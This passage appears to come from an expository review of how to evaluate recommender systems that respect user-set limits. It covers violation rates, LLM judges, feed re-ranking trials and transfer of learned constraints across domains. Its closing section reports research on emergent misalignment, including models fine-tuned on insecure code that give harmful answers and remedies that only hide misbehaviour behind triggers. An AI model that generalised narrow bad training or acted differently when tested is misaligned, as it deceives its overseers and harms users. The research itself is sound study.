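| GPT-5.2 | 0.042 | 4.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 0.014 | 0.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, SafeCRS | 0.235 | 2.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SafeCRS | 0.270 | 1.9% |

Violation rates alone may not show which system is safest or whether training helped. Training raised Qwen3-8B's rate. The Gemini system had the lowest rate, but it found almost none of the games that Reddit users had suggested. Hao and colleagues warn that some of the lowest rates may come from systems that rarely recommend a game in the catalogue, since the evaluation can't count a violation for a game it has no ratings for.

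### An agent that already knows the rule

A constrained system will usually earn less reward than an unconstrained one, for two reasons. The constraint rules out some popular films, and a system that has learned it imperfectly may also avoid allowed films by mistake. Comparing the learner with an agent that has the true rule, as Balakrishnan and colleagues did, separates the two effects.

Suppose the unconstrained system earns an average reward of 0.80 per evening, the agent with the rule 0.70 and the learner 0.66. The mother's limit lowers the reward by 0.10, and learning it from examples lowers it by another 0.04. If the learner earned 0.75 instead, it would most likely be showing forbidden films, which the violation count would confirm or refute.

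The comparison is easy in an experiment whose designers wrote the rule. For a real account, nobody has the complete rule, but the mother could judge a random sample of 200 films, and the service could compare both systems on those films.

### Where the truth about violations comes from

In the BCTS film experiment, the ground truth was a table of age bands and genres. With such a table, it is clear whether any film satisfies the constraint, and checking takes no effort. But the system's features included every genre the rule depended on, so the experiment could not test a constraint that depends on something missing from the features.

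Content ratings, such as those in the SafeCRS oracle, come from people who have seen the films. Hao and colleagues prefer a fixed oracle to a language model that judges each recommendation, because the oracle is cheaper to run and gives the same answer every time. But the oracle can be wrong, and SafeCRS used it to remove films from its training examples, penalise violations during training and measure violations in the test. If the oracle wrongly lists a film as free of jump scares, the model can learn to recommend it and the test will count it as safe. Only an independent source can expose such errors, so the human checks are important even though they are small.

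Human annotators can judge things that no rating covers, but they disagree, and averaging their answers hides the disagreement. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) measured how much people disagree about the values that social media posts express. They chose about 5,200 posts from the feeds of 281 American users of X. Then 1,079 Americans each rated 30 posts, with a median of six raters per post. They scored each post from 0 to 6 on 19 values from a standard psychological scheme, including tradition, humility and personal security. Before rating, they all completed a short training and passed a test of whether they understood the values.

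The researchers compared ratings using Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 if two raters put the 19 values in the same order and about 0 if their orders are unrelated.

| A person's ratings compared with | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.165 |
| Another person | 0.201 |
| The average of the other raters | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned on posts with high agreement | 0.294 |
| A model adjusted to that person | 0.334 |

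These figures understate the agreement. Most posts express few values, so most scores are 0. If two people each see one faint value in a post but choose different ones, they agree on 17 of the 19 scores, yet their correlation is about −0.05. If neither sees any values, they agree perfectly, but the correlation is undefined and the analysis leaves the post out. Epstein and colleagues therefore advise using the figures only to compare raters and models.

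Disagreement can also be measured in points on the 0 to 6 scale, which is easier to interpret. One person's score differed from the average of the other raters by 1.1 points overall, 1.6 for humility and caring, and 0.4 for personal security. Some of the disagreement was related to the raters' own values. For 8 of the 19 values, how much a person held the value helped predict how strongly they saw it in a post.

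To adjust the model to a person, the researchers asked 25 questions about posts that had divided people in a pilot study. The resulting predictions agreed with a person's ratings better than another person's ratings did, partly because one person's ratings are noisy and a model that predicts the average avoids much of the noise. Before the adjustment, the fine-tuned model did about as well as the average of eight or more people, and the adjustment raised the correlation by a further 0.04. The test used new posts but no new people, so it doesn't show how well 25 answers would work for someone whose other ratings the model had never seen.

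Whether a film contains a gun is a more factual question than whether a post expresses humility, and people would probably agree about it more. Whether a film is "too frightening" is closer to the humility question. For limits like that, the mother's own judgments should be the standard, rather than the average opinion of six strangers. Their average would flag films she finds acceptable when she is more relaxed than they are, and miss films she would reject when she is stricter.

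Her verdicts will contain slips too, and she can estimate how many by judging the same films again a month later. Suppose she reverses 4% of her answers. If slips are independent and her views haven't changed, she slips on about 2% of the films each time, since she reverses an answer when she slips on one occasion but not the other. Even a perfect service would then appear to have a violation rate of about 2%.

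### Language models as judges, and requests that need questioning

A language model can judge thousands of replies that have no ratings. *RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026), a benchmark published in September, used three language models to grade how recommenders handle requests that they shouldn't simply fulfil.

The benchmark has 4,623 flawed requests about films, news, local businesses, sports products and books. Each comes with a record of the user's history and the available items. Language models wrote a sound request for each case and then changed as little as possible to introduce one flaw. The flaws fall into four groups:

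- The request leaves out something essential. A user asks which of two weight benches will hold "my weight and the plates" without saying how much that is.
- It contradicts itself or the record.
- It depends on information the system doesn't have, such as the font size of a book.
- It is out of bounds. Half of this group asks for actions the system can't take, such as scheduling a delivery. The other half, 218 requests, breaks a safety, legal or privacy limit, like a request for a novel to give the user ideas for vivisecting animals.

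The 11 models in the test were not told to look for flaws. The table gives averages over the models. A reply counts as fabricated if it uses made-up facts or information from outside the record.

| Group | Share of flaws noticed | Replies with fabricated facts |
|---|---|---|
| Something missing | 10.0% | 15.2% |
| Contradiction | 62.9% | 11.4% |
| Information unavailable | 76.8% | 17.9% |
| Out of bounds | 67.2% | 6.6% |
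| All | 51.5% | 13.4% |

Nine of the models flagged between 54% and 60% of the flaws, and two older Llama models flagged about 20%. A model could flag every flaw by objecting to every request, so Chen and colleagues also tested the models on 400 of the sound versions. The models wrongly objected in only 24 of 4,400 replies (0.55%), far less often than they missed real flaws.

The third kind of flaw could affect the mother who worries about animals dying. If the catalogue has no label for animal deaths, the service should tell her that it can't check. The models missed this kind of flaw almost a quarter of the time, and a service that did the same would confidently recommend films to her without knowing whether animals die in them.

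The researchers could also read the written reasoning of seven of the models. In 27% of the cases where the reasoning identified the flaw, the final reply omitted it. This share was 73% for requests with something missing. An evaluation of a recommender should therefore score what the user sees.

The benchmark measures how models handle requests built to contain a flaw, not how often real requests contain one. Its grades also depend on three judge models, all of which were among the 11 models tested. Two graduate students checked 500 replies and agreed with the judges 82.6% of the time on average. Agreement was 95.2% on whether a reply noticed the flaw, but only 71.4% on how well it dealt with the flaw. Agreement was just 39.6% on whether replies to out-of-bounds requests stuck to the evidence, so the 6.6% in the table deserves little weight.

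Even an accurate judge can distort a low violation rate. Suppose a judge catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of acceptable films. If the true rate is 1%, it will flag

0.9 × 1% + 0.02 × 99% ≈ 2.9%

of recommendations, and about two-thirds of those are false alarms. If s is the share of violations the judge catches and f is the share of acceptable films it wrongly flags, then

true rate = (flagged rate − f) / (s − f)

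which recovers the 1%. Estimating s and f requires a sample that the mother has judged herself. When the true rate is far below f, a small error in f swamps the result, so she would do better to check each flagged film.

### What a test with no violations proves

Suppose a test finds no violations in n recommendations. The true rate could still be above zero, since rare events often fail to turn up. If each recommendation is independently a violation with probability p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still reasonably consistent with a clean test is the one that would produce such a test 5% of the time:

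(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If n randomly chosen recommendations contain no violations, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is about 3/n. For 50,000 recommendations, that is 0.006%, or about one violation in 16,700. If the mother checks five random recommendations a week for a year and finds nothing wrong, she has checked 260, and the bound is about 1.2%. A single violation would raise the bound to about 4.7/n.

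Balakrishnan and colleagues' system had a clean result of this kind at σ = 0, after 100,000 random teaching questions. But its 50,000 recommendations per run were not independent. Each run used at most 800 films, so each film came up at least 62 times on average. Because the permissibility estimates were frozen, the system would tend to treat a film much the same way each time, so 62 correct decisions about one film are little more evidence than a single correct decision.

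A standard correction replaces n with an effective number of trials:

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of trials per film and ρ (rho) is how strongly results for the same film go together, from 0 to 1. With m = 62.5 and ρ = 0.5, 50,000 trials count as about 1,600 and the bound rises to 0.19%. With ρ = 1, only the 800 films count and the bound is about 0.4%. A clean test can't show which value of ρ is right, since it contains no violations to compare, so the cautious choice is 1.

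All five runs also used the same 100 users, so the repeats add little evidence about other users. Even if the system recommended something to each of the 100 and none saw a violation, up to 3% of similar users could still see one.

### Violations that fall on a few people

Like a budget for violations, a low average violation rate still allows one account to receive only forbidden films. If 1,000 children each receive 100 recommendations, one such account raises the average by only 0.1 percentage points.

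An evaluation should therefore also report the share of users with at least one violation, the rate for the worst-affected users and the rate for each kind of limit. Violations are likely to be concentrated among a few users, because a service that gets one mother's limit wrong will get it wrong every evening.

Breaking the results down leaves fewer cases in each group. The SafeCRS test set has only about six conversations about animal deaths, so even if none of those lists contained a violation, the upper bound on the violation rate for such lists would be 39%. (This figure comes from the exact equation because the 3/n shortcut is inaccurate for so few cases.) A benchmark meant to protect people with rare sensitivities needs to include more cases involving them than their share of real users would supply.

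### Logs, simulations and field trials

The easiest way to test a new recommender is to use records from the old one. This often works well for checking compliance. Researchers run the new system on past situations and ask the mother or an oracle about the films it picks, without having a child watch them. The method doesn't work for limits on sequences, because different notifications today would lead to different situations tomorrow.

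Usefulness is harder to measure from logs, because they don't contain the child's response to films she never saw. If the old system chose randomly with known probabilities, researchers can reweight its results. For example, if it showed a comedy on 20% of evenings and the new system would show it on 60%, each comedy evening in the log counts three times. If the old system never showed the comedy, reweighting can't estimate how the child would respond to it.

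A simulation relies on a model of how people behave, so its results are only as accurate as that model. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) uses logged data to simulate switching X users from the platform's ranking to a chronological feed. The chronological feed increased engagement in about a third of the months studied, so a researcher with one month of data could easily get the direction of the effect wrong.

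The paper compares its approach with a field experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, who randomly assigned X users to either the chronological feed or the platform's ranked feed for seven weeks. Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one increased users' engagement and made their political opinions more conservative. Switching in the other direction had no comparable effects, partly because users had started following conservative activists while on the ranked feed and kept following them afterwards. We therefore can't infer the effect of removing a recommender from a test that adds one. If a parent sets a limit late, earlier recommendations may still shape what her daughter looks for.

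### Re-ranking partisan hostility on X

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed what people saw on X without the company's help (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, *Science*, 2025). The preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), gives the details.

A browser extension intercepted each participant's "For You" feed, and a language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and support for partisan violence. A post with at least four of them counted as hostile. The researchers ran two randomised experiments in parallel. In one, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed. In the other, it inserted hostile posts taken from other participants' feeds. Each experiment had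 a control group whose feed kept its order. After three days without changes, the interventions ran for seven days.

In July and August 2024, during the presidential campaign, the researchers recruited American adults who identified as Democrats or Republicans. Of 1,662 who qualified, 1,256 finished: 727 in the experiment that reduced hostile posts and 529 in the one that increased them. The main outcome was how warmly they felt towards supporters of the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100. The table gives differences from the control group, with 95% confidence intervals for warmth. For reposts and likes, it gives the control group's rate and then the treated group's.

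| Outcome | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth, in the survey afterwards | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Warmth, in short surveys within the feed | +3.24 (1.21 to 5.27) | −2.56 (−4.53 to −0.59) |
| Anger, within the feed | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness, within the feed | −3.68 | +4.38 |
| Posts reposted | 0.74%, 0.46% | 0.52%, 1.07% |
| Posts liked | 4.96%, 4.15% | 4.48%, 5.46% |

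Piccardi and colleagues compare the changes in warmth to about three years of the long-term rise in American partisan hostility. Two points out of 100 is a small change for one person, and both intervals for the later survey come close to zero. But the two experiments moved warmth in opposite directions by similar amounts, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The effects on anger and sadness did not appear in the later survey.

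None of the differences in engagement was statistically significant, and the researchers conclude that any effect would be small, but the table doesn't fully support that conclusion. People who saw fewer hostile posts reposted about 38% less than their control group, and people who saw more of them reposted about twice as much. The researchers chose the sample size to detect changes in warmth, so the trial was probably too small to rule out a loss of engagement that a company would care about.

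Participants who were meant to see fewer hostile posts saw 91% fewer than the control group, as measured by the same kind of automatic labelling used to decide which posts to move. That is a big reduction for a ranking system but would not satisfy a strict ban. Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that the team was concerned about censorship, so it did not remove any posts.

The trial was also limited to people who used X in a desktop browser, and it excluded the 27% of candidates whose feeds were less than 5% political. The final survey came the day after the experiment ended, so it could not measure how long the warmer feelings lasted.

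*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, March 2026) reports that, in a larger trial, alternative rankings reduced polarization without sacrificing engagement. The trial used a browser extension that could reorder and add posts on Facebook, X and Reddit. The researchers randomly assigned two-sevenths of the users to a control group and one-seventh to each alternative ranking. Between July and September 2024, 17,095 people installed the extension, but only 9,386 kept it for at least a week, and 5,294 still had it the following January.

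Losing so many people can bias a trial if some rankings drive away more users than others. Those who stay may be the ones who liked the new ranking, which would make the results look better than they would for everyone. Stray and colleagues reduced the problem by collecting behavioural data from people who still had the extension but skipped the final survey.

These trials measured whether a change to the feed had the social effect that the researchers wanted. None of them tested a limit that a user or a parent had set. A trial of the film service would need to randomise whole families and ask each mother to judge a random sample of what her child was shown. It would also need to follow up the families who left, because a mother who finds a horror film on the tablet may well delete the app before anyone records the failure.

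## Whether a learned constraint holds in new settings

Suppose the film service adds games to the nine-year-old's account. Her mother has already judged dozens of films and would rather not start again. *Transfer* means using a constraint learned in one setting in another, without new teaching there. It gets harder as more changes:

1. New items: the service adds films that the mother never judged.
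2. New users: another family opens an account, and the service applies what it learned from the first one.
3. A changed population: the service launches in another country, where the mix of families and films is different.
4. A new domain: the service recommends games, which have different features from films.

In their film experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues taught BCTS on 200 films and tested it on new ones. But the system received only a list of genres for each film, so it couldn't tell a new horror comedy from one that the teacher had already judged.

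The experiment used the same 100 users throughout. BCTS keeps separate weights for each user, so it would have none for a new user, even though everyone in the same age band had identical limits. A version with one weight for each pair of age band and genre would need 70 weights instead of 1,000, and it would need no teaching for a new twelve-year-old. Sharing weights would work perfectly in that experiment, but real mothers of nine-year-olds disagree about limits, so for them shared weights could only provide a first guess.

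The warfarin experiment used the same algorithm in a second domain, but the researchers trained it from scratch with verdicts on doses, using nothing it had learned about films. The two experiments show that the method works in both domains, but they don't test whether a constraint learned in one holds in the other.

### What can be carried over

A learned constraint is usually a set of weights on features, and a weight is useful only where its feature exists. A weight on "romance" doesn't help to judge a puzzle game. If the service describes both films and games by how violent and how frightening they are, on a scale from 0 to 3, it can reuse those weights. Suppose it has learned from the mother's film verdicts that

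permissibility = 1 − 0.3 × violence − 0.2 × fright

A game with a violence score of 2 and no frightening scenes gets 0.4, and a slightly spooky game with no violence gets 0.8. With a threshold of 0.7, the service would block the violent game and allow the spooky one, although the mother has never judged a game.

This assumes that a violence score of 2 matters equally to the mother in films and games. In a film, her daughter watches somebody get hit, but in a game, the daughter does the hitting. The mother may find that worse, or may find it so cartoonish that she doesn't mind.

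Many games also have features that films lack, such as chat with strangers, which may worry the mother more than anything on the screen. If the designers include an entry for chat, it will be 0 for every film, so the mother's verdicts on films leave its weight at 0 and the service treats chat as harmless.

A filter could use the uncertainty estimates in BCTS to catch this. With v = 0.3, suppose a game's estimated permissibility is 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.03, based on the features it shares with films. The standard deviation of the chat weight is still 0.3, because none of the mother's verdicts have involved chat. If the game has chat, the combined standard deviation is about √(0.03² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.30. A filter that subtracts two standard deviations gets 0.84 without chat and about 0.30 with it, so it would block the version with chat until the mother had given some verdicts on games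 with chat.

### A bound on the error in a new domain

Domain adaptation, the branch of machine learning that studies such moves, has a standard bound on how badly a learned rule can do. Let a rule's error be the share of items on which it disagrees with the mother. For any rule h that the system could learn,

error on games ≤ error on films + D + u

D is a distance between the two catalogues. It is the largest difference, over all pairs of rules the system could learn, between how often the two rules disagree on films and how often they disagree on games. The last term, u, is the lowest total error, on films plus games, that a single rule can achieve.

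The proof is short. Call that best single rule h*.

1. If h misjudges a game, either h* misjudges it too or the two rules disagree on it. So the error of h on games is at most the error of h* on games plus the rate at which they disagree on games.
2. By the definition of D, that rate is at most the rate at which they disagree on films, plus D.
3. If they disagree on a film, one of them has misjudged it. So they disagree on films at most as often as the sum of their errors there.

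Adding these up gives the error of h on films, plus D, plus the two errors of h*, which sum to u.

In the violent cartoon example, suppose the mother objects to violence, but the system has learned from her verdicts that she allows only animation. The two rules disagree on 5% of the films, so the system is 95% accurate there. All the games are animated, and 40% of them are violent. The learned rule allows every game, so its error rises to 40%. Here u is 0, because "no violence" is right in both domains. If no other pair of rules has a larger change in disagreement between films and games, D is 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.35, and the bound is 5% + 35% + 0 = 40%, which equals the actual error.

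The service can estimate the error on films from held-back verdicts, and it can estimate D from descriptions of films and games without asking the mother anything. If D is large, her film verdicts may leave open questions that matter for games. But u depends on her verdicts in both domains, and transfer was supposed to spare her from giving verdicts on games.

Sometimes u is large no matter how much she teaches. Suppose she accepts slapstick violence in films but not in games, and 20% of the items in each catalogue contain it. If no feature shows whether an item is a film or a game, a rule must either allow slapstick in both and be wrong about 20% of the games, or forbid it in both and be wrong about 20% of the films. In either case, u is at least 20%.

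A change in the population is often easier to handle. In the simplest case, *covariate shift*, the mix of people or items changes but the right answer for each stays the same. In this case, u is 0 if the system can learn the right rule.

The bound is less useful for a strict limit, because it counts a needless exclusion the same as a violation. It also averages over the whole catalogue, whereas the service recommends only the items that look most appealing. A direct check is probably better. If the mother judges 60 games picked at random from those the service would recommend and forbids none, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 5% on the violation rate. If she forbids several, the service needs to learn her limits for games separately.

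### Moving fairness preferences between datasets

Blandin and Kash (2024) test transfer more directly. In *Learning Fairness from Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, they use an expert's decisions to infer how the expert weighs fairness, then apply the same weights to other data. Their systems are classifiers, not recommender systems, and make a yes-or-no prediction about each record, such as whether a person has a high income.

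Each record has a sensitive attribute (race, in two categories), some other attributes and a true answer. Blandin and Kash describe a classifier's behaviour by twelve measures, including:

- accuracy, the share of predictions that are right
- demographic parity, which is 1 minus the gap between the two groups' rates of positive predictions
- equal opportunity, which is 1 minus the same gap among people whose true answer is yes.

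They assume that the expert maximises a weighted sum of such measures. The weights are then the expert's preferences, and inverse reinforcement learning can look for them as it did for the mother's notifications. Their algorithm, FairIRL, works like this:

1. Compute the twelve measures for the expert's decisions. Together they define a point in twelve dimensions.
2. Start with a random classifier and compute its point.
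3. Find the flat boundary, or hyperplane, that separates the expert's point from all the learner's points with the widest margin. The direction at right angles to it gives the weights.
4. Find the classifier that maximises the weighted sum.
5. Add that classifier's point to the learner's points and return to step 3. Stop when the margin is very small or starts to grow.
6. Take the weights from the round with the smallest margin, and find the best classifier for them on the new dataset.

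In an invented example with two measures, accuracy and demographic parity, the expert scores (0.80, 0.98). A random classifier scores (0.50, 1.00) because it treats both groups alike. The hyperplane separating these two points gives weights of about (1.00, −0.07), so the next classifier is trained almost entirely for accuracy and scores (0.85, 0.70). The expert is less accurate than this classifier but much fairer. Separating the expert from both earlier points gives weights of about (0.65, 0.76), so the next classifier has to do well on both measures. In the actual experiments, the margin settled in fewer than 15 rounds.

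Steps 4 and 6 use a *linear program*, a standard method for maximising a weighted sum subject to linear limits. The unknowns are how often the classifier outputs yes and no for each kind of record. The parity gap, |a − b|, isn't linear, but its negative is the smaller of a − b and b − a, so the program adds a variable that can't exceed either one. If parity has a positive weight, maximising the sum raises this variable to the smaller of the two, so it equals −|a − b|.

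Another constraint stops the classifier from using the true answers, which the expert couldn't see. Without it, FairIRL could produce a perfectly accurate classifier and would treat the expert's honest mistakes as deliberate.

#### Three tests

Blandin and Kash used four existing fairness algorithms, rather than people, as the experts. One is designed to achieve demographic parity and another equal opportunity. A third is designed to equalise two error rates between the groups, and the fourth keeps each group's prediction errors within set bounds. For comparison, they trained a "clone" of each expert, a classifier that learns to predict the expert's decisions. They ran each experiment 25 times with different random samples.

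The first experiment tested recovery on new records from the same US income dataset. The learned weights were easy to recognise for the first two experts, with a large weight on demographic parity for one and on equal opportunity for the other. FairIRL matched three of the four experts more closely than the clones did. It did slightly worse than the clone for the expert that bounds each group's errors, and the learned weights for that expert had no clear pattern.

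The researchers then learned weights from decisions about people in Massachusetts and used them to train classifiers for Mississippi, where incomes are much lower. FairIRL came closer to experts trained directly on Mississippi data than the clones did, especially when the expert favored fairness over accuracy. It did slightly worse on two measures for two of the experts. One of these measures was predictive parity (whether positive predictions are right equally often in both groups), which the linear program can't represent.

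Copying an expert's decisions can fail in a new state because the mix of jobs within each racial group may differ. Suppose an expert approves 60% of office workers and 20% of farm workers, and in the first state half of each racial group works in offices. Both groups then have a 40% approval rate. If 70% of one group and 30% of the other work in offices in the second state, the same decisions approve 48% of the first group and 32% of the second. A model that clones the expert's decisions therefore loses parity, whereas one that uses a weight on parity makes new decisions that restore it.

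In the last test, Blandin and Kash applied weights learned from the income dataset to a new domain, predicting whether homes in districts of Boston had high or low values. For the first two experts, FairIRL's classifiers performed much like experts trained on the housing data. For the other two, the researchers call the performance "decent". The clones could not be used in this test because they were trained on people's attributes and could not process records about districts.

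#### How much this shows

These results are the best evidence here that a learned preference can transfer between domains. But fairness measures are unusually easy to transfer. Demographic parity requires only two groups and a yes-or-no prediction, so its definition is the same for incomes and houses. The mother's limit has no ready-made measure, so someone would have to decide what counts as violence in a game.

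The comparison with the clones is also uneven. FairIRL received the Mississippi records with their true incomes, while the clones received nothing from Mississippi, so some of FairIRL's advantage may come from training on local data. A company that knew which fairness algorithm it was using could run that algorithm again in the new state, as the researchers did to produce their standard of comparison. FairIRL would be most useful when the expert is a person or a system whose rules nobody can inspect, but neither the Mississippi test nor the Boston test used a human expert.

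Blandin and Kash describe FairIRL's mismatch with the fourth expert as a strategic choice of a better trade-off, and note that FairIRL sometimes scored higher than the expert on fairness. That may be welcome in a fairness tool, but it isn't what the expert demonstrated. A film service would be wrong to change the mother's limit in order to improve on it.

The FairIRL paper acknowledges that the method can learn a biased expert's bias, and that different weights may explain the same decisions equally well. Weights that lead to the same decisions in one setting can lead to different ones in another. In the notification example, penalties of 1 and 50 for each notification after the third fitted the mother's behaviour equally well. If three children shared the tablet, a fourth notification could earn 3 by being opened once by each child. The system would send it with a penalty of 1 but not with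 a penalty of 50.

### SafeCRS on games

Hao and colleagues trained SafeCRS, the language-model recommender, separately for films and games. For games, they put each model through both training stages on 10,257 conversations from a Reddit forum where people ask for suggestions. They write that they applied the training pipeline identically in both domains, and they claim "strong cross-domain generalizability" because SafeCRS did well on games too. But they reused the method, as in the warfarin experiment, and didn't test whether a model trained on films respects limits on games.

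They also built a separate safety oracle for games. It uses the age ratings and content descriptors that the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB) gives to games, and it covers 9,722 titles and ten sensitivities. If none of a game's descriptors matches the user's sensitivity, the risk is 0. Otherwise the risk depends only on the age rating:

| Rating | Risk if a descriptor matches |
|---|---|
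| Everyone | 0.2 |
| Everyone 10+ | 0.4 |
| Teen | 0.6 |
| Mature 17+ | 0.8 |
| Adults Only 18+ | 1.0 |

The threshold for a violation is 0.66, as it was for films, so only games rated Mature or Adults Only can count as violations. A Teen game with the descriptor "Blood" passes even if the user asked to avoid gore. The film oracle, by contrast, rules out a film for the same sensitivity if a volunteer reported blood, however mild the film's ratings. If the mother asked for no blood, her daughter's games could contain far more of it than her daughter's films without the evaluation recording a violation. This difference may help explain why GPT-5.2's violation rate was 35.1% on films and only 4.0% on games.

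The next table shows how each training stage changed the results on games. Each cell gives Recall@10, then violations in the top five.

| Model | Before training | After fine-tuning | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.005 / 1.9% | 0.121 / 10.2% | 0.179 / 7.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.014 / 0.9% | 0.222 / 3.1% | 0.300 / 2.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.053 / 4.0% | 0.212 / 10.5% | 0.245 / 5.5% |
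| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.059 / 4.7% | 0.247 / 3.2% | 0.291 / 1.9% |

Training on games raised relevance a great deal, as it did on films, but three of the four models ended with more violations than they started with, whereas on films all four ended with fewer. Hao and colleagues write that the game results mirror the film results, which is true only of relevance. Part of the increase in violations is probably an artefact, since the untrained models rarely named a game in the catalogue. Even so, the smallest model's violation rate after training was 0.1% on films and 7.7% on games, nearly twice GPT-5.2's rate on games. The same method can evidently produce different levels of compliance in different settings.

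A real test of transfer would have the film-trained model recommend games without further training, and compare it with both an untrained model and one trained on games. The datasets already allow this because they share several sensitivities, including gore, horror and drug use.

A limit stated in words may not need much transfer. "Nothing gory" applies to games as well as films, and a language model can interpret it in both. The service mainly needs a good oracle for games. It is unclear how well a model interprets a mother's own words, since the training and test conversations used the same stock sentences.

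### Altruism learned in a cooking game

Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, tried to transfer a value from one task to a very different one. They argue that an AI system should learn the values of the community it works in by watching people, much as a child does. An earlier version appeared as the preprint *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (2023).

The researchers recruited 300 American adults, of whom 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino, to play a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Each player had 60 seconds to cook and deliver as many onion soups as possible. A second cook, controlled by a program, had a longer walk to the onions and signalled for help. The player could help by passing an onion across a bridge, but this used up time. In the first round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup delivered, and White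 participants shared 0.14.

The researchers used inverse reinforcement learning to infer a separate reward function from each group's play. They first applied these functions to six new kitchen layouts, some of which made sharing easier and some harder. In all six, the function learned from Latino participants assigned sharing a higher value relative to cooking than the function learned from White participants did. The features and the task were the same, so this is closer to testing a recommender on new films than to testing it in a new domain.

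*Culturally-attuned AI* then describes a donation task with no kitchen in it. An agent starts with 5 units of money and another agent starts with 2. Both have expenses of 1 or 2 units at every step and receive occasional income, but the first agent earns much more. At each step, it can keep its money or donate 1 unit. It learns what to do by trial and error, using three rewards:

- 1 for having money, based on the learned value of having onions in the pot.
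- An amount for the other agent having money, based on the learned value of the other cook having an onion. This was 0.27 for the Latino-trained agent and 0.08 for the White-trained one.
- A penalty of 1 for running out.

The Latino-trained agent donated more often. Both agents tended to donate when they had plenty and the other agent had run out.

This result follows almost directly from the design, because the two agents differed only in how much reward they received for the other's welfare, and one would expect the agent with the higher reward to give more. The difficult part of the transfer was deciding that an onion in the other cook's hands corresponds to money in the other agent's account. The researchers did that by hand, as they acknowledge, and they suggest that future systems should learn such general features themselves.

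Oliveira and colleagues also had no data on how people behave in the donation task. If Latino participants didn't donate more than White participants, the agents would have carried over a value that their teachers don't hold in that setting. Oliveira and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, citing a study in which Maasai men played an economic game differently when the researcher described it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition. If framing alone can change how generous people are, a mother's attitude to violence could easily differ between films and games.

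The experiment also gives reason for caution about applying one user's limits to another. The standard deviation of sharing was 0.28 among Latino participants and 0.21 among White participants, at least twice the difference of 0.10 between the averages. A person's group is therefore a poor predictor of how much that person shares, and a family's background would likewise be a poor basis for guessing its limits. The groups also differed in gender, which the researchers mention as another possible influence; 78% of the White participants were women, compared with 52% of the Latino participants.

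### When narrow training spreads

A language model can apply what it learns to new settings without anyone matching features by hand, and what it learns from a narrow task sometimes spreads much further than its developers intended. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, describe the best-known case, which Betley and colleagues discovered. After fine-tuning on only insecure code, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make quick money. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment* and have since produced it with bad advice on various subjects and even with training data that looks harmless.

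It is easy to mistake other things for this effect. A model trained on bad medical advice may give more bad medical advice, which is just what it learned to do. Fine-tuning may also damage a model's general ability, so that its answers get worse without any change in its conduct. Domingues and colleagues built a benchmark, EMERGE, to separate these cases:

1. Fine-tune a model on a dataset of bad behaviour.
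2. For nearly every such dataset, fine-tune a second copy on the same prompts with good answers, as a control.
3. Test the models for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content, leaving out any test question from the same domain as the training data.
4. Compare the rates with those of the original model, and check whether its ability, coherence or willingness to answer has changed.

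The study covered eight models and 13 datasets. The controls showed almost no increase in bad behaviour, so the bad answers in the training data caused the increase, not the prompts or fine-tuning itself. Models with nearly the same overall rate of bad behaviour often differed in which kinds they showed, which a single score would hide.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the spread also varies across test questions. They could use a model's internal activity on particular questions before fine-tuning to predict how well it would behave on those questions afterward. They also tried different learning schedules, and found no strong case where changing the schedule made a model behave better elsewhere while it learned the narrow task equally well.

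Researchers still disagree about why the effects of narrow training spread. Domingues and colleagues list several explanations, including that fine-tuning strengthens a "misaligned persona" already in the model and that the model picks up the intent implied by its training data. Known remedies reduce the effect but don't remove it. Some only hide it, so the model passes standard tests but misbehaves when a prompt resembles its training data or contains some other trigger.

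None of these experiments involved a recommender, but they are relevant to one that a company fine-tunes. El and Zou found that training on an audience's choices made models somewhat less truthful on the tasks they were trained for. If a company trained a film recommender on clicks and it learned to give less weight to a parent's instruction, it might do the same when recommending games or answering ordinary questions, and a test on films alone would miss this.

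The controls in EMERGE don't settle whether good conduct spreads in the same way, and so whether a model trained to respect limits on films would respect them everywhere. Their purpose was to show that good answers cause no harm. Uneven spread also matters more for good conduct than for bad. A limit that carries over to nine-tenths of other questions still fails on the remaining tenth, and a bad habit that spread to just a tenth of questions would be a serious problem.

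Developers could test the film service using the design of EMERGE. They would fine-tune two copies of a model on the same film requests, one with lists chosen for clicks and the other with lists that respect each user's stated limits. They would then ask both copies and the original model to recommend games and books under similar limits. They would also need to check that the recommendations were still relevant.
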